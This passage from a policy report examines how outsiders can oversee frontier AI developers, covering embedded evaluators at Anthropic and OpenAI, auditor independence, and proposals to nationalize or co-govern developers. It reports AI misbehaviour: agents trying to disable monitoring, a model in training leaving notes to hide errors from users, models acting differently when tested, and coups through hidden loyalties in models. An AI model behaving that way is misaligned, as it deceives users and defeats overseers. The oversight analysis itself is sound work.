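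In INPO's early decades, most electric utilities had regional monopolies, so a manager from Ohio could inspect a plant in Georgia without becoming a competitive threat. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill praised INPO in 2011 but warned that oil companies would worry more than utilities about revealing secrets to competitors. AI developers have even more reason to worry, because a Google engineer who joined a team inspecting Anthropic could learn from its logs which methods had sped up its research. Anthropic redacted that information from METR's report to keep it from other developers.

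Members of the Frontier Model Forum share warnings about attacks because doing so helps each protect itself and gives away little. They have less reason to share evidence of acceleration, because the most informative parts are also the most useful to a rival. A developer would probably tell the others that its agents had tried to disable monitoring long before it told them why its experiments had become twice as productive.

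FINRA offers a better model for this evidence, because its permanent staff examine a broker's records without showing them to other brokers. An AI body could employ its own specialists, bar them from joining a developer for a year or two, and give members only industry-wide figures. A small membership makes cheating easier to deter, but it also lets members learn more about each other from those figures. If three developers had sped up by factors of 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0, the body would report an average of 1.6. The slowest could then work out that the other two averaged 1.75 and might decide to hurry.

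A body that received the evidence might still not pass it on. INPO gave the NRC some of its reports on the condition that the commission keep them confidential. When a campaign group sued for them, a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish. The public could not read the reports, but the regulator could, and it also had its own inspectors stationed at every plant.

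An equivalent law for AI would require the body's staff to send unredacted acceleration findings to a public agency, which could keep them confidential. California's recommendations would require this of licensed verifiers. Without such a duty, an industry body could gather better evidence than any government has and share it with officials only when its members agreed.

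## Can evaluators placed inside the companies close the gap?

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer, with access to internal systems, records or staff. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. By November each had signed agreements, on very different terms.

### What a pre-release tester misses

Outside testers usually see a model late. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. For GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and working alone for long periods. Such tests can show what a model can do, but they reveal much less about how it came to behave that way. They also can't cover a model the company never hands over.

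Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators could observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to employees. Some misbehaviour appears during training and may be hard to find afterwards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users. Someone testing only the finished model could easily have missed this, especially since models may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

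Access to decisions and staff probably matters more than access to models for tracking AI acceleration. An evaluator who sat in on planning meetings would know within days if managers moved a third of their computing power for experiments to AI agents, or if a team stopped reviewing the agents' code, and she could ask why. METR relied heavily on such explanations when it studied Anthropic's records.

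Access helps evaluators little if they don't have time to use it. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit examine its records. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. They had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. They still established how large the attack was.

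### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

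Anthropic then gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, CNA reported on 15 October (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes many of the terms on his blog, thezvi.

| Arrangement | Task, with length where announced | Staff and messages | Who pays | Limits on publication |
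|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Test models, their alignment and their safeguards; funding planned over five years | Employee-like access promised, details unsettled | Anthropic | Tighter than METR's, as of October |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and company practices | Staff can share information as with a colleague | METR | No veto, but Anthropic can redact set categories |
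| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Look for covert subversion by models; six people for four months | Approved staff only, no Slack | Unclear; OpenAI supplies computing power | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in one large training run | By agreement, no Slack | METR | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's alignment tests; six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Approved researchers only, no Slack | Unclear; OpenAI supplies computing power | As for METR, and no results on internal-only models |
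| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs by studying models' inner workings | "Deep access" to models and systems, no Slack | Unclear | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, publishes some findings |

Each developer chose its own evaluator. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluator's team. None of the agreements, as announced, appears to require an evaluator to send its findings to a government, so officials would read the same redacted reports as everyone else.

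The Accenture agreement is harder to judge than the others because so much of it is unsettled. In September, Anthropic described embedded evaluators as having access comparable to an employee's, but a month later METR was the only evaluator with that access. Anthropic has three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the top tier also get employee-like access.

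METR's terms at Anthropic still exclude customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. Much of the best evidence of acceleration is of this kind. METR did its November study of acceleration under a much broader redaction right, so it is a poor test of how the narrower categories will work.

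A more basic limitation of OpenAI's programme is that its four assessments test whether its models misbehave and whether its staff would notice, but none of them, as described, measures how fast OpenAI's research is moving or how much of the work AI does. Even if all four succeeded, the public would still depend on OpenAI for those figures.

Apollo also works under an unusual rule about what employees tell it. When an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitoring system was off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only if it verifies the claim independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company block publication of a true statement when no log survives. Readers could still learn that OpenAI had refused to confirm something,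 which would hurt the company more than if they never knew the question had come up.

### The dispute over employee-like access

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, thinks the November programme falls far short. She points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

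OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

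On any ordinary reading, the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Most employees can message colleagues without asking permission, and they stay longer than six weeks. Employee-like access need not mean access to everything, since companies also restrict what their own staff can see. But METR's agreement with Anthropic shows that a developer can go much further than OpenAI has. The lack of standards is a fair reason to start small, but standards were also lacking in September, when Altman made the promise.

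OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assignment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. A second, wider assessment depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. He still welcomes the programme as a first step. The work it covers is valuable because METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed.

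### The October dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He wrote that talking to METR had been his job, and he believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

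Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three researchers had described. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond work with an outside evaluator, but it didn't publish the evidence.

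The public record doesn't settle who is right. The three researchers may have broken rules that any company would enforce, or OpenAI may have used minor breaches as a pretext. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi documents that all three had publicly expressed alarm about AI or criticised the company before they were dismissed. That somewhat supports their suspicion, but it also means OpenAI had tolerated their criticism for a time. The researchers feared that the company would use the case to cut off METR, but it signed a new, though narrow, agreement with METR the following month.

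Whoever is right, an engineer who has seen a colleague lose his job, apparently over conversations with METR, and who doesn't know what he said wrong, has good reason to keep her own conversations short. The FAA had a similar problem when Boeing employees acting on its behalf feared what would happen if they reported being pressured. An embedded evaluator needs staff to volunteer information she doesn't know to ask for, and frightened employees will hold it back.

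The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 don't cover an employee who reports to an evaluator from a nonprofit. A written rule on what staff may tell evaluators would remove some of the danger to such employees. Anthropic has gone some way towards one by letting its staff talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about named categories of information.

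### Who the evaluator depends on

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". Their minimum conditions, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, are that frontier AI companies do not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that no payment or other reward depends on what it finds.

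Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. In December 2025 it agreed to train 30,000 consultants to help companies adopt Claude, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic and Accenture also planned to invest together in a centre to design new products based on Claude. If Faculty found a serious flaw in a Claude model, the report could cost Accenture sales. Moving Faculty to OpenAI would not avoid the problem, because Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier.

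Accenture has the advantage of being large enough to survive losing one client, and its experience with businesses may help it notice how a model behaves in ordinary use. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

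An evaluator that publishes a critical report can lose much more than one year's profit from the client. Suppose a client brings it $5 million a year in profit and renews each year with 90% probability. Ignoring interest, each renewal is worth $50 million in expected profit. If a critical report lowers the chance of the next renewal to 60%, the evaluator's expected loss is 30% of $50 million, or $15 million, which is three years' profit. A contract that pays the same fee for any finding would not remove this incentive to avoid criticizing the client. If someone other than the client chose next year's evaluator by lottery, a critical report would not affect the evaluator's chance of being hired again.

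METR avoids part of the problem by taking no money from AI companies or their executives, but it depends on their cooperation and has accepted free use of their models. Critics including David Sacks, the former White House adviser, have also questioned its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's findings at Anthropic were not especially favorable to the company, which is some evidence against bias, though a friendly evaluator might also publish awkward findings and soften the worst ones. Refusing payment also limits how many people METR can assign. Its team for the Anthropic study was small, and a paid consultancy could send many more people.

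Goodfire's position is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. An evaluator that wanted to be bought by the company it was assessing would have a strong reason to please that company. Goodfire's refusal suggests it cares about staying separate, but its work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to a specialist contractor than an auditor.

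### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when auditors stop depending on the companies they audit. Many industrial plants there had to choose and pay their own private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the regulator, they randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for 2009 and 2010. One group kept the existing system. In the other, they randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors earned more for accurate readings.

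Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, a pattern unlikely to come from honest mistakes. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Firms that audited plants under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones can't explain the whole improvement.

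Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a normal distribution, a cut of that size would move a plant from the middle of the old group to about the 42nd percentile. The worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely, made most of the reductions.

The experiment is good evidence that auditors' incentives can corrupt their reports and that changing those incentives can help. It can't show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together. A government that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

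AI also lacks several things that made the reform work in Gujarat. A second auditor can put another probe in the same chimney and expect roughly the same reading. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration covered a wide range, so two honest teams might publish very different figures. Repeat checks would work better on the raw data, where a second team could confirm that the evaluator had copied test scores correctly, included every model and kept any inconvenient logs.

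A lottery would also be harder to run among AI companies than among hundreds of plants with many competent auditors. There are fewer than ten frontier developers and perhaps a handful of qualified evaluators, so conflicts of interest could leave only one or two evaluators in the draw. Frequent rotation would waste knowledge too, because a new team at Anthropic would have to relearn much of what METR had worked out about the company's records. Terms of two or three years, with a public body making the assignments, might be a reasonable compromise.

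Finally, plants in Gujarat could not refuse an audit, and the regulator could shut them down. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same four economists, describes another part of their work, in which the regulator made extra inspections of randomly chosen plants. These uncovered more violations but barely reduced average pollution, since most of the violations were too small for the regulator to punish heavily. Better information changed the plants' behaviour mainly where they had reason to fear the regulator's response.

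### Access without authority

Anthropic compares its scheme to the resident examiners whom supervisors place in large banks. Those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to raise capital, while METR's staff at Anthropic don't work for any such agency. Even with that authority behind them, bank examiners sometimes failed to challenge what they saw.

Suppose an embedded evaluator learns that a training run has produced agents that do research three times as fast, and that nobody can monitor them properly. She can tell the managers, who may already know. If they disagree with her, the run continues. She can publish a report after the company has checked it for confidential material, which may take weeks. Her contract probably determines whether she can warn an official in the meantime.

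Evaluators can still influence the people who decide. In the month METR reported that Anthropic's pace had doubled, the company postponed its next pretraining run and acknowledged that it was near its own threshold. METR's work may have contributed, though Anthropic already had most of the evidence and had made its own commitments. The study had no comparable effect in Washington.

Lawmakers could close part of the gap by requiring evaluators to send unredacted findings to a public agency within days, and by protecting the evaluators and the employees who speak to them. The agency would then know much of what the developer knows while there was still time to act. But it would also need the legal power to halt a training run, and so far neither the evaluators nor any American agency clearly has the power to do so because of acceleration alone.

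## Does the mismatch justify nationalizing or co-governing AI developers?

An embedded evaluator may see a dangerous training run without being able to stop it. A government could combine the knowledge with the authority to act by taking over some or all of a developer's decisions. Under co-governance, the developer stays private but the state shares formal control over some decisions, while nationalization means the state owns the developer outright.

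Public stakes in AI companies drew support from opposite ends of American politics in 2026. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take half of each large AI company. That same week, President Trump said his team would "look into" a public ownership stake, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. Altman suggested that every leading developer give 5% of its equity to a US fund, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. A 5% stake would bring in money, but it would not show officials what a model was doing inside the company or let them stop it. Arrangements that transfer some control differ in who would have the evidence and who could stop the model.

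| Arrangement | Who would hold the evidence | Who could order a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Officials resident in the company | The company, but officials could read it and ask questions | The company, or an agency if the law gave it that power |
| Government-appointed directors | Managers, who brief the board | The board, if the government's directors could win a vote |
| Veto share | The company, which must seek approval for listed decisions | The government, for listed decisions only |
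| Public-private project | The government and the companies together | Whoever the founding law or contract puts in charge |
| Full ownership | The government | The government |

### Directors with public duties

Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centers, chips or advanced robotics. Each would issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held 50% of every class of stock. A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million, which would halve existing shareholders' stakes.

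Seven commissioners would vote the government's stock. The president would appoint them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to one party. The commissioners would put as many representatives on each company's board as their votes allowed. The representatives would have to promote public safety, workers' welfare and fair competition, among other goals, and shareholders could not successfully sue them for putting those goals ahead of profit.

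With half the votes, the government could block a motion but not pass one, so if its directors proposed stopping a training run and the vote was tied, the run would continue. At Anthropic, the co-founders' company would fall from 50.1% of the general votes to about 25%, so the government would need only a few allies among the other shareholders. But managers start most training runs without asking shareholders or the board, so a run might never come to a vote.

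*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way for the public to slow AI down. But the bill forbids the commissioners from using their votes in rival companies to coordinate how those companies compete, and a joint slowdown could easily count as coordination. If it did, the commissioners might be able to slow one company only by letting its rivals pull ahead. *An End to AI Competition*, from the American Action Forum, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that representatives with identical legal goals would vote alike at every company whatever the bill says. Congress could resolve this by permitting coordination on safety and forbidding it on prices.

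The United States has put presidentially appointed directors on a company's board before. The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 set up Comsat, a private company, to build a commercial satellite network. The president appointed three of its 15 directors, while communications companies and other shareholders elected the rest. The three could attend meetings and read board papers, but the other directors could outvote them 12 to 3, and the act didn't specify how their role differed from that of the other directors. The government had stronger powers through the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated the company's rates.

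A director also depends heavily on what managers tell the board. Even Boeing's chief project engineer missed basic facts about MCAS, and a director who meets with managers a few times a year would have less chance of noticing them. Government directors at an AI developer would need their own technical staff with access to test results and logs.

### A veto that keeps the plant open

A veto share, often called a golden share, lets a government block certain decisions without owning much of the company. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* describes how the Trump administration made one a condition of letting a Japanese company buy US Steel in 2025. US Steel now needs the president's consent to cut its promised investment, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, send jobs abroad or close certain plants early.

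The *Hindustan Times* editorial *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* says the administration has already used this power to stop the company from closing a plant in Illinois. The veto worked partly because a plant closure is hard to hide. An AI developer can start a training run, or give a new model to its researchers, without outsiders noticing. A veto over such steps would work only if the developer had to ask permission beforehand, and officials would learn a good deal from the requests.

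The US Steel veto also mostly stops the company from cutting back. If Congress copied it for AI, a president who wanted to win a race with China could forbid a developer to postpone a training run or cut its research budget. Anthropic's delay in November 2026 might have needed the president's approval. A veto meant to control acceleration would have to cover different decisions, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting a new model that the company hasn't yet secured work on its successor.

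### The argument for a government project

In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for going further, in *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagined a joint venture between the developers, the large cloud companies and the government, with a few hundred researchers at a secure site. He did not expect literal nationalization, and thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

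Espionage is central to his case. He thinks a company probably can't protect its models from a determined foreign state without the intelligence agencies, which could vet staff and guard data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (December 2026) that it was entirely possible China was stealing model weights and so had fuller access to American frontier models than the US government did. If that is right, the mismatch is worse than it looks, because a rival state can study the models themselves while the US government has to wait for a summary of them.

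Aschenbrenner also thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. He describes a week in which safety tests on the latest model are ambiguous and the government receives an intelligence report that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. A three-month delay would give researchers time to understand the test results. Today the developer would have those results and the government would have the report, but in a joint project one person could read both before deciding whether to delay.

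A single owner would also have less reason to race. In the earlier two-company game, A and B earn a combined 20 if both slow down, 14 if only one races, and 8 if both race, after subtracting their share of the harm. Someone who owned both would slow both down, even if he cared nothing about outsiders, because he gains nothing when a customer moves from A to B. This is probably the best economic argument for merging the developers.

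But the merger ends the race only among the companies it includes. If B is a Chinese developer, the American owner faces the original dilemma. A government that counted all the harm should still slow down, since racing adds $6 billion a quarter in sales and causes $30 billion in harm. It would race if it valued staying ahead at more than the $24 billion difference, as a government that expects AI to decide future wars easily could.

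Aschenbrenner admits that a government project might be incompetent. The American atomic bomb effort began badly. Its committee ignored an important British report for months and made the physicist Enrico Fermi wait a long time for $6,000. Aschenbrenner still prefers a government chain of command, because courts, elections and military officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained governments, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs failed their first test.

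Some people on the left want full ownership for a different reason. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that a few very rich men should not control. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he writes that he wants to expropriate the companies and never meant to rescue their owners.

The Constitution makes nationalization difficult because the government must pay fair compensation for property it takes. Anthropic's share offering is expected to value the company at up to $2 trillion, and buying it at that price would cost more than a quarter of a year's federal spending. Sanders's bill tries to avoid the expense by calling the transfer a tax, which the companies would challenge in court. A president probably couldn't act without Congress, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman had no authority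 to seize the country's steel mills on his own during the Korean War.

### An agency that promoted and regulated

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is the closest American precedent for a state that both held the evidence and made the decisions. From 1947 it owned the country's nuclear material and weapons plants, though contractors ran most of the plants. In 1954 Congress allowed companies to own reactors and told the AEC to both encourage the new industry and regulate its safety.

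The AEC was well informed. Its national laboratories employed many of the country's best reactor scientists, and it could order studies of how bad an accident could be. A 1957 study estimated that the worst case might kill 3,400 people. When researchers updated the work in 1964 and 1965 for larger reactors, they found the toll could be far higher. The AEC gave Congress's atomic energy committee only a general account of the results and did not publish them. The working papers came out in 1973, after outsiders demanded them.

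Something similar happened with emergency cooling, the system meant to flood an overheating reactor with water. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, the water largely failed to reach the simulated core. The AEC issued interim safety rules and went on licensing reactors. Public hearings began in 1972, and critics from the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned the rules in detail. Experts from the AEC's own laboratories then testified that they also had doubts. Much of what the agency knew became public only because of outsiders.

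Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to another agency. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. The AEC was not solely to blame for its choices, since Congress had told it to promote nuclear power and many members wanted more reactors quickly. An AI agency created under a law that required it to win a race would be under the same pressure.

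Government-owned weapons plants still needed outside enforcement. In June 1989, the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a Department of Energy plant near Denver, over suspected environmental crimes. The contractor that ran the plant later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. One part of the government can therefore police another, but only if it remains separate and has its own legal powers.

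### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic suggests how a government might use control over an AI developer. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon the previous July. Thubron writes in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon* that the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful uses. When negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label more often used for foreign adversaries. The department formalized the designation in early March, and defense contractors then had to certify that they were not using Anthropic's models in military work.

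The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts ruled differently. In California, Judge Rita Lin found in August that the government's actions stemmed from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticizing it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In Washington, an appeals court voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation.

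The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but said the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to stop it from doing contracted military work. The dissenting judge replied that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

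The Pentagon had a reasonable point about who should decide, since an elected government has a better claim than a company to determine how an army uses its weapons, and commanders can't rely on a tool that may refuse a lawful order. But the Pentagon opposed safety limits and wanted more freedom to use the model. The dispute wasn't about how fast Anthropic's research was moving, so it is only indirect evidence of how the government would treat an acceleration. Still, it gives little reason to expect that state control would mean caution.

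The dispute also shows that the government could punish Anthropic more easily than it could compel it. The designation cut the company off from defense work, yet Amodei did not drop his conditions. $200 million was a little over two days of the company's average revenue in the first half of 2026. Losing defense contractors as customers may have cost more, but the government still had no vote on Anthropic's board and no right to rewrite Claude's restrictions.

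If the government had appointed directors to Anthropic's board or owned the company outright, it might have had both. Officials could then have settled the matter privately, and Congress, the courts and the public might never have learned that anyone had objected. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse, explain its reasons and sue. The head of a government laboratory could resign in protest, but the laboratory would probably carry on without him.

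### Too much power in one place

*Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), written for the research organization Forethought, examines what would happen if Western governments merged their countries' leading efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger might make secrets easier to guard, because spies would have fewer targets, and would probably reduce racing among Western developers. Their best guess is still that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain.

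Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explained one form of that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Someone who wants to seize power normally needs help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that obstacle. A leader might openly build systems that obey only him. A small group might hide a loyalty in a model that passes it on to its successors. Or one group might have much better AI than everyone who would resist it.

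A merged project makes the last of these more likely, because no rival institution would have comparable systems. It could also make a hidden loyalty harder to find, since fewer independent teams would examine the models. But a private company that gained a long lead would pose much the same danger. Aschenbrenner warns that a chief executive with superintelligence could overthrow the government. The danger depends mainly on how many independent people would have to cooperate or stay silent, and a badly designed project could make that number very small.

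The same reasoning applies to accidents. Suppose a company, a public agency and an outside evaluator each have a 70% chance of recognizing a dangerous training run and saying so. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it or stay silent is 2.7%. If they merge into one organization that gives a single judgment with the same 70% chance, the chance of failure is 30%. Real observers share information and make the same mistakes, so having three would help less than this suggests. But secrecy rules in a national security project would make it harder for anyone inside to contradict the official view.

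Merging the developers into one would also remove a useful check, because officials could no longer compare different companies' estimates, as researchers did with the banks.

Economists usually object that state ownership slows progress. The R Street Institute claims that government ownership of transformative technology companies "reliably produces stagnation, cronyism, and competitive decline". Intel is a possible exception. The government took a stake of about 10% in August 2025, and Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that the shares had roughly quintupled by the following June, although the stake may have had little to do with it. Someone who wants slower AI research might welcome some stagnation. The bad outcome would be for state ownership to remove the benefits of competition, such as lower prices and a choice of products, without slowing research toward more dangerous models.

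Ownership can also give the state a financial interest in speed. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) points to Norway, whose wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies. The fund does not seem to have made those companies greener, and dependence on them has discouraged the government from acting on climate change. Sanders's fund would start at about $7 trillion and could pay out 5%, or $350 billion, a year. If all of that went to direct payments, each American would get about $1,000 a year. A slowdown that halved the companies' value would in time halve the payment, and a politician who supported the slowdown would have to explain the cut to voters.

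Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, worries about a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once. He would put any stake in a separate fund with limited voting rights, strictly separated from the regulators. This arrangement should reduce the conflict of interest, but it would also give officials little control through the stake, so the government would still need a regulator with access and authority.

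Hadshar and Davidson note that a merged American project might widen the lead over China enough to calm the race, or might alarm China into speeding up. A military project seems more likely to alarm it. Aschenbrenner proposes sharing control with allied democracies and offering other countries the peaceful benefits if they give up their own superintelligence projects. Forethought has also explored a project run jointly by several governments. More partners would make it harder for one leader to misuse the project, but would slow decisions and give spies more people to recruit.

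### Ignorance, incapacity and will

Each arrangement helps with some of the reasons authorities fail to act and may make others worse.

| Arrangement | Officials don't know | Officials can't act | Officials choose not to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident officials | Mostly cured, with full access and enough skill | Not cured without a separate power to halt | Unchanged, but the company and outside critics can still object |
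| Government directors | Partly cured, since managers write the briefings | Cured only if they can win votes | Depends on who appoints them |
| Veto share | Partly cured, through requests for approval | Cured for listed decisions | Unchanged, and the veto may block a slowdown |
| Public-private project | Mostly cured | Cured if the chain of command is clear | Unchanged, with fewer people free to object |
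| Full ownership | Mostly cured | Mostly cured, if the researchers stay | Possibly worse, if the state profits from speed |

Even full government ownership would not guarantee that the officials with authority to act saw the evidence of acceleration, because evidence can fail to reach the top of an agency, as it did at the FAA. The government would also lose much of the developer's expertise if researchers left, and many of them are foreign citizens who might not pass security vetting.

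Changing who owns an AI developer is less able to fix an unwillingness to act. Wiblin describes Trump as strongly opposed to pacing AI development and to any binding regulation. If the government had owned Anthropic in November 2026, his appointees would have received METR's unredacted findings and could have stopped the next training run, but they might well have ordered it to start early instead. Wiblin also reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development. But the new Democratic majorities in Congress will need 60 votes in the Senate to pass most laws, and 67 there and 290 in the House to override a veto.

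Sanders's commission partly addresses this, since the president could remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. Courts might strike down that protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar one for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, though that agency had a single director and the commission would have seven commissioners. A national AI project of any design would also pass to the next president, whose aims nobody can know in advance.

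### Whether inspection would be enough

The earlier model of an authority and a better-informed developer gives a rough idea of what ownership adds. Suppose that, compared with what the public interest requires, the developer wants 0.3 more freedom for its research and the government wants 0.1 more. If the developer decides, the average loss to the public is 0.090. If the government owns the company and knows everything, the loss is 0.010. If the government can only inspect the company and give binding orders, and inspection shows which quarter of the scale contains the truth, the loss is about 0.015.

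In this example, inspection with a power to halt therefore gives more than 90% of the benefit of ownership. If the government is as eager for speed as the developer, the loss stays at 0.090 under ownership and is about 0.095 under inspection, so neither improves on leaving the developer alone. The figures depend on the assumptions, but the ranking seems sound. Ownership adds only the facts that inspectors miss, and it helps only if the state's aims are better than the company's.

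The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shows that resident government oversight of privately owned facilities can work. Utilities own their reactors, NRC inspectors work at every plant, and the commission can order a shutdown, as it did at Peach Bottom. An AI version would need a law giving resident officials access to test results, logs and staff, and giving their agency the power to stop internal training and research as well as product releases. Placing 20 specialists at each of six developers would cost $60 million a year, at $500,000 per specialist. The officials would also need protection from company and political pressure.

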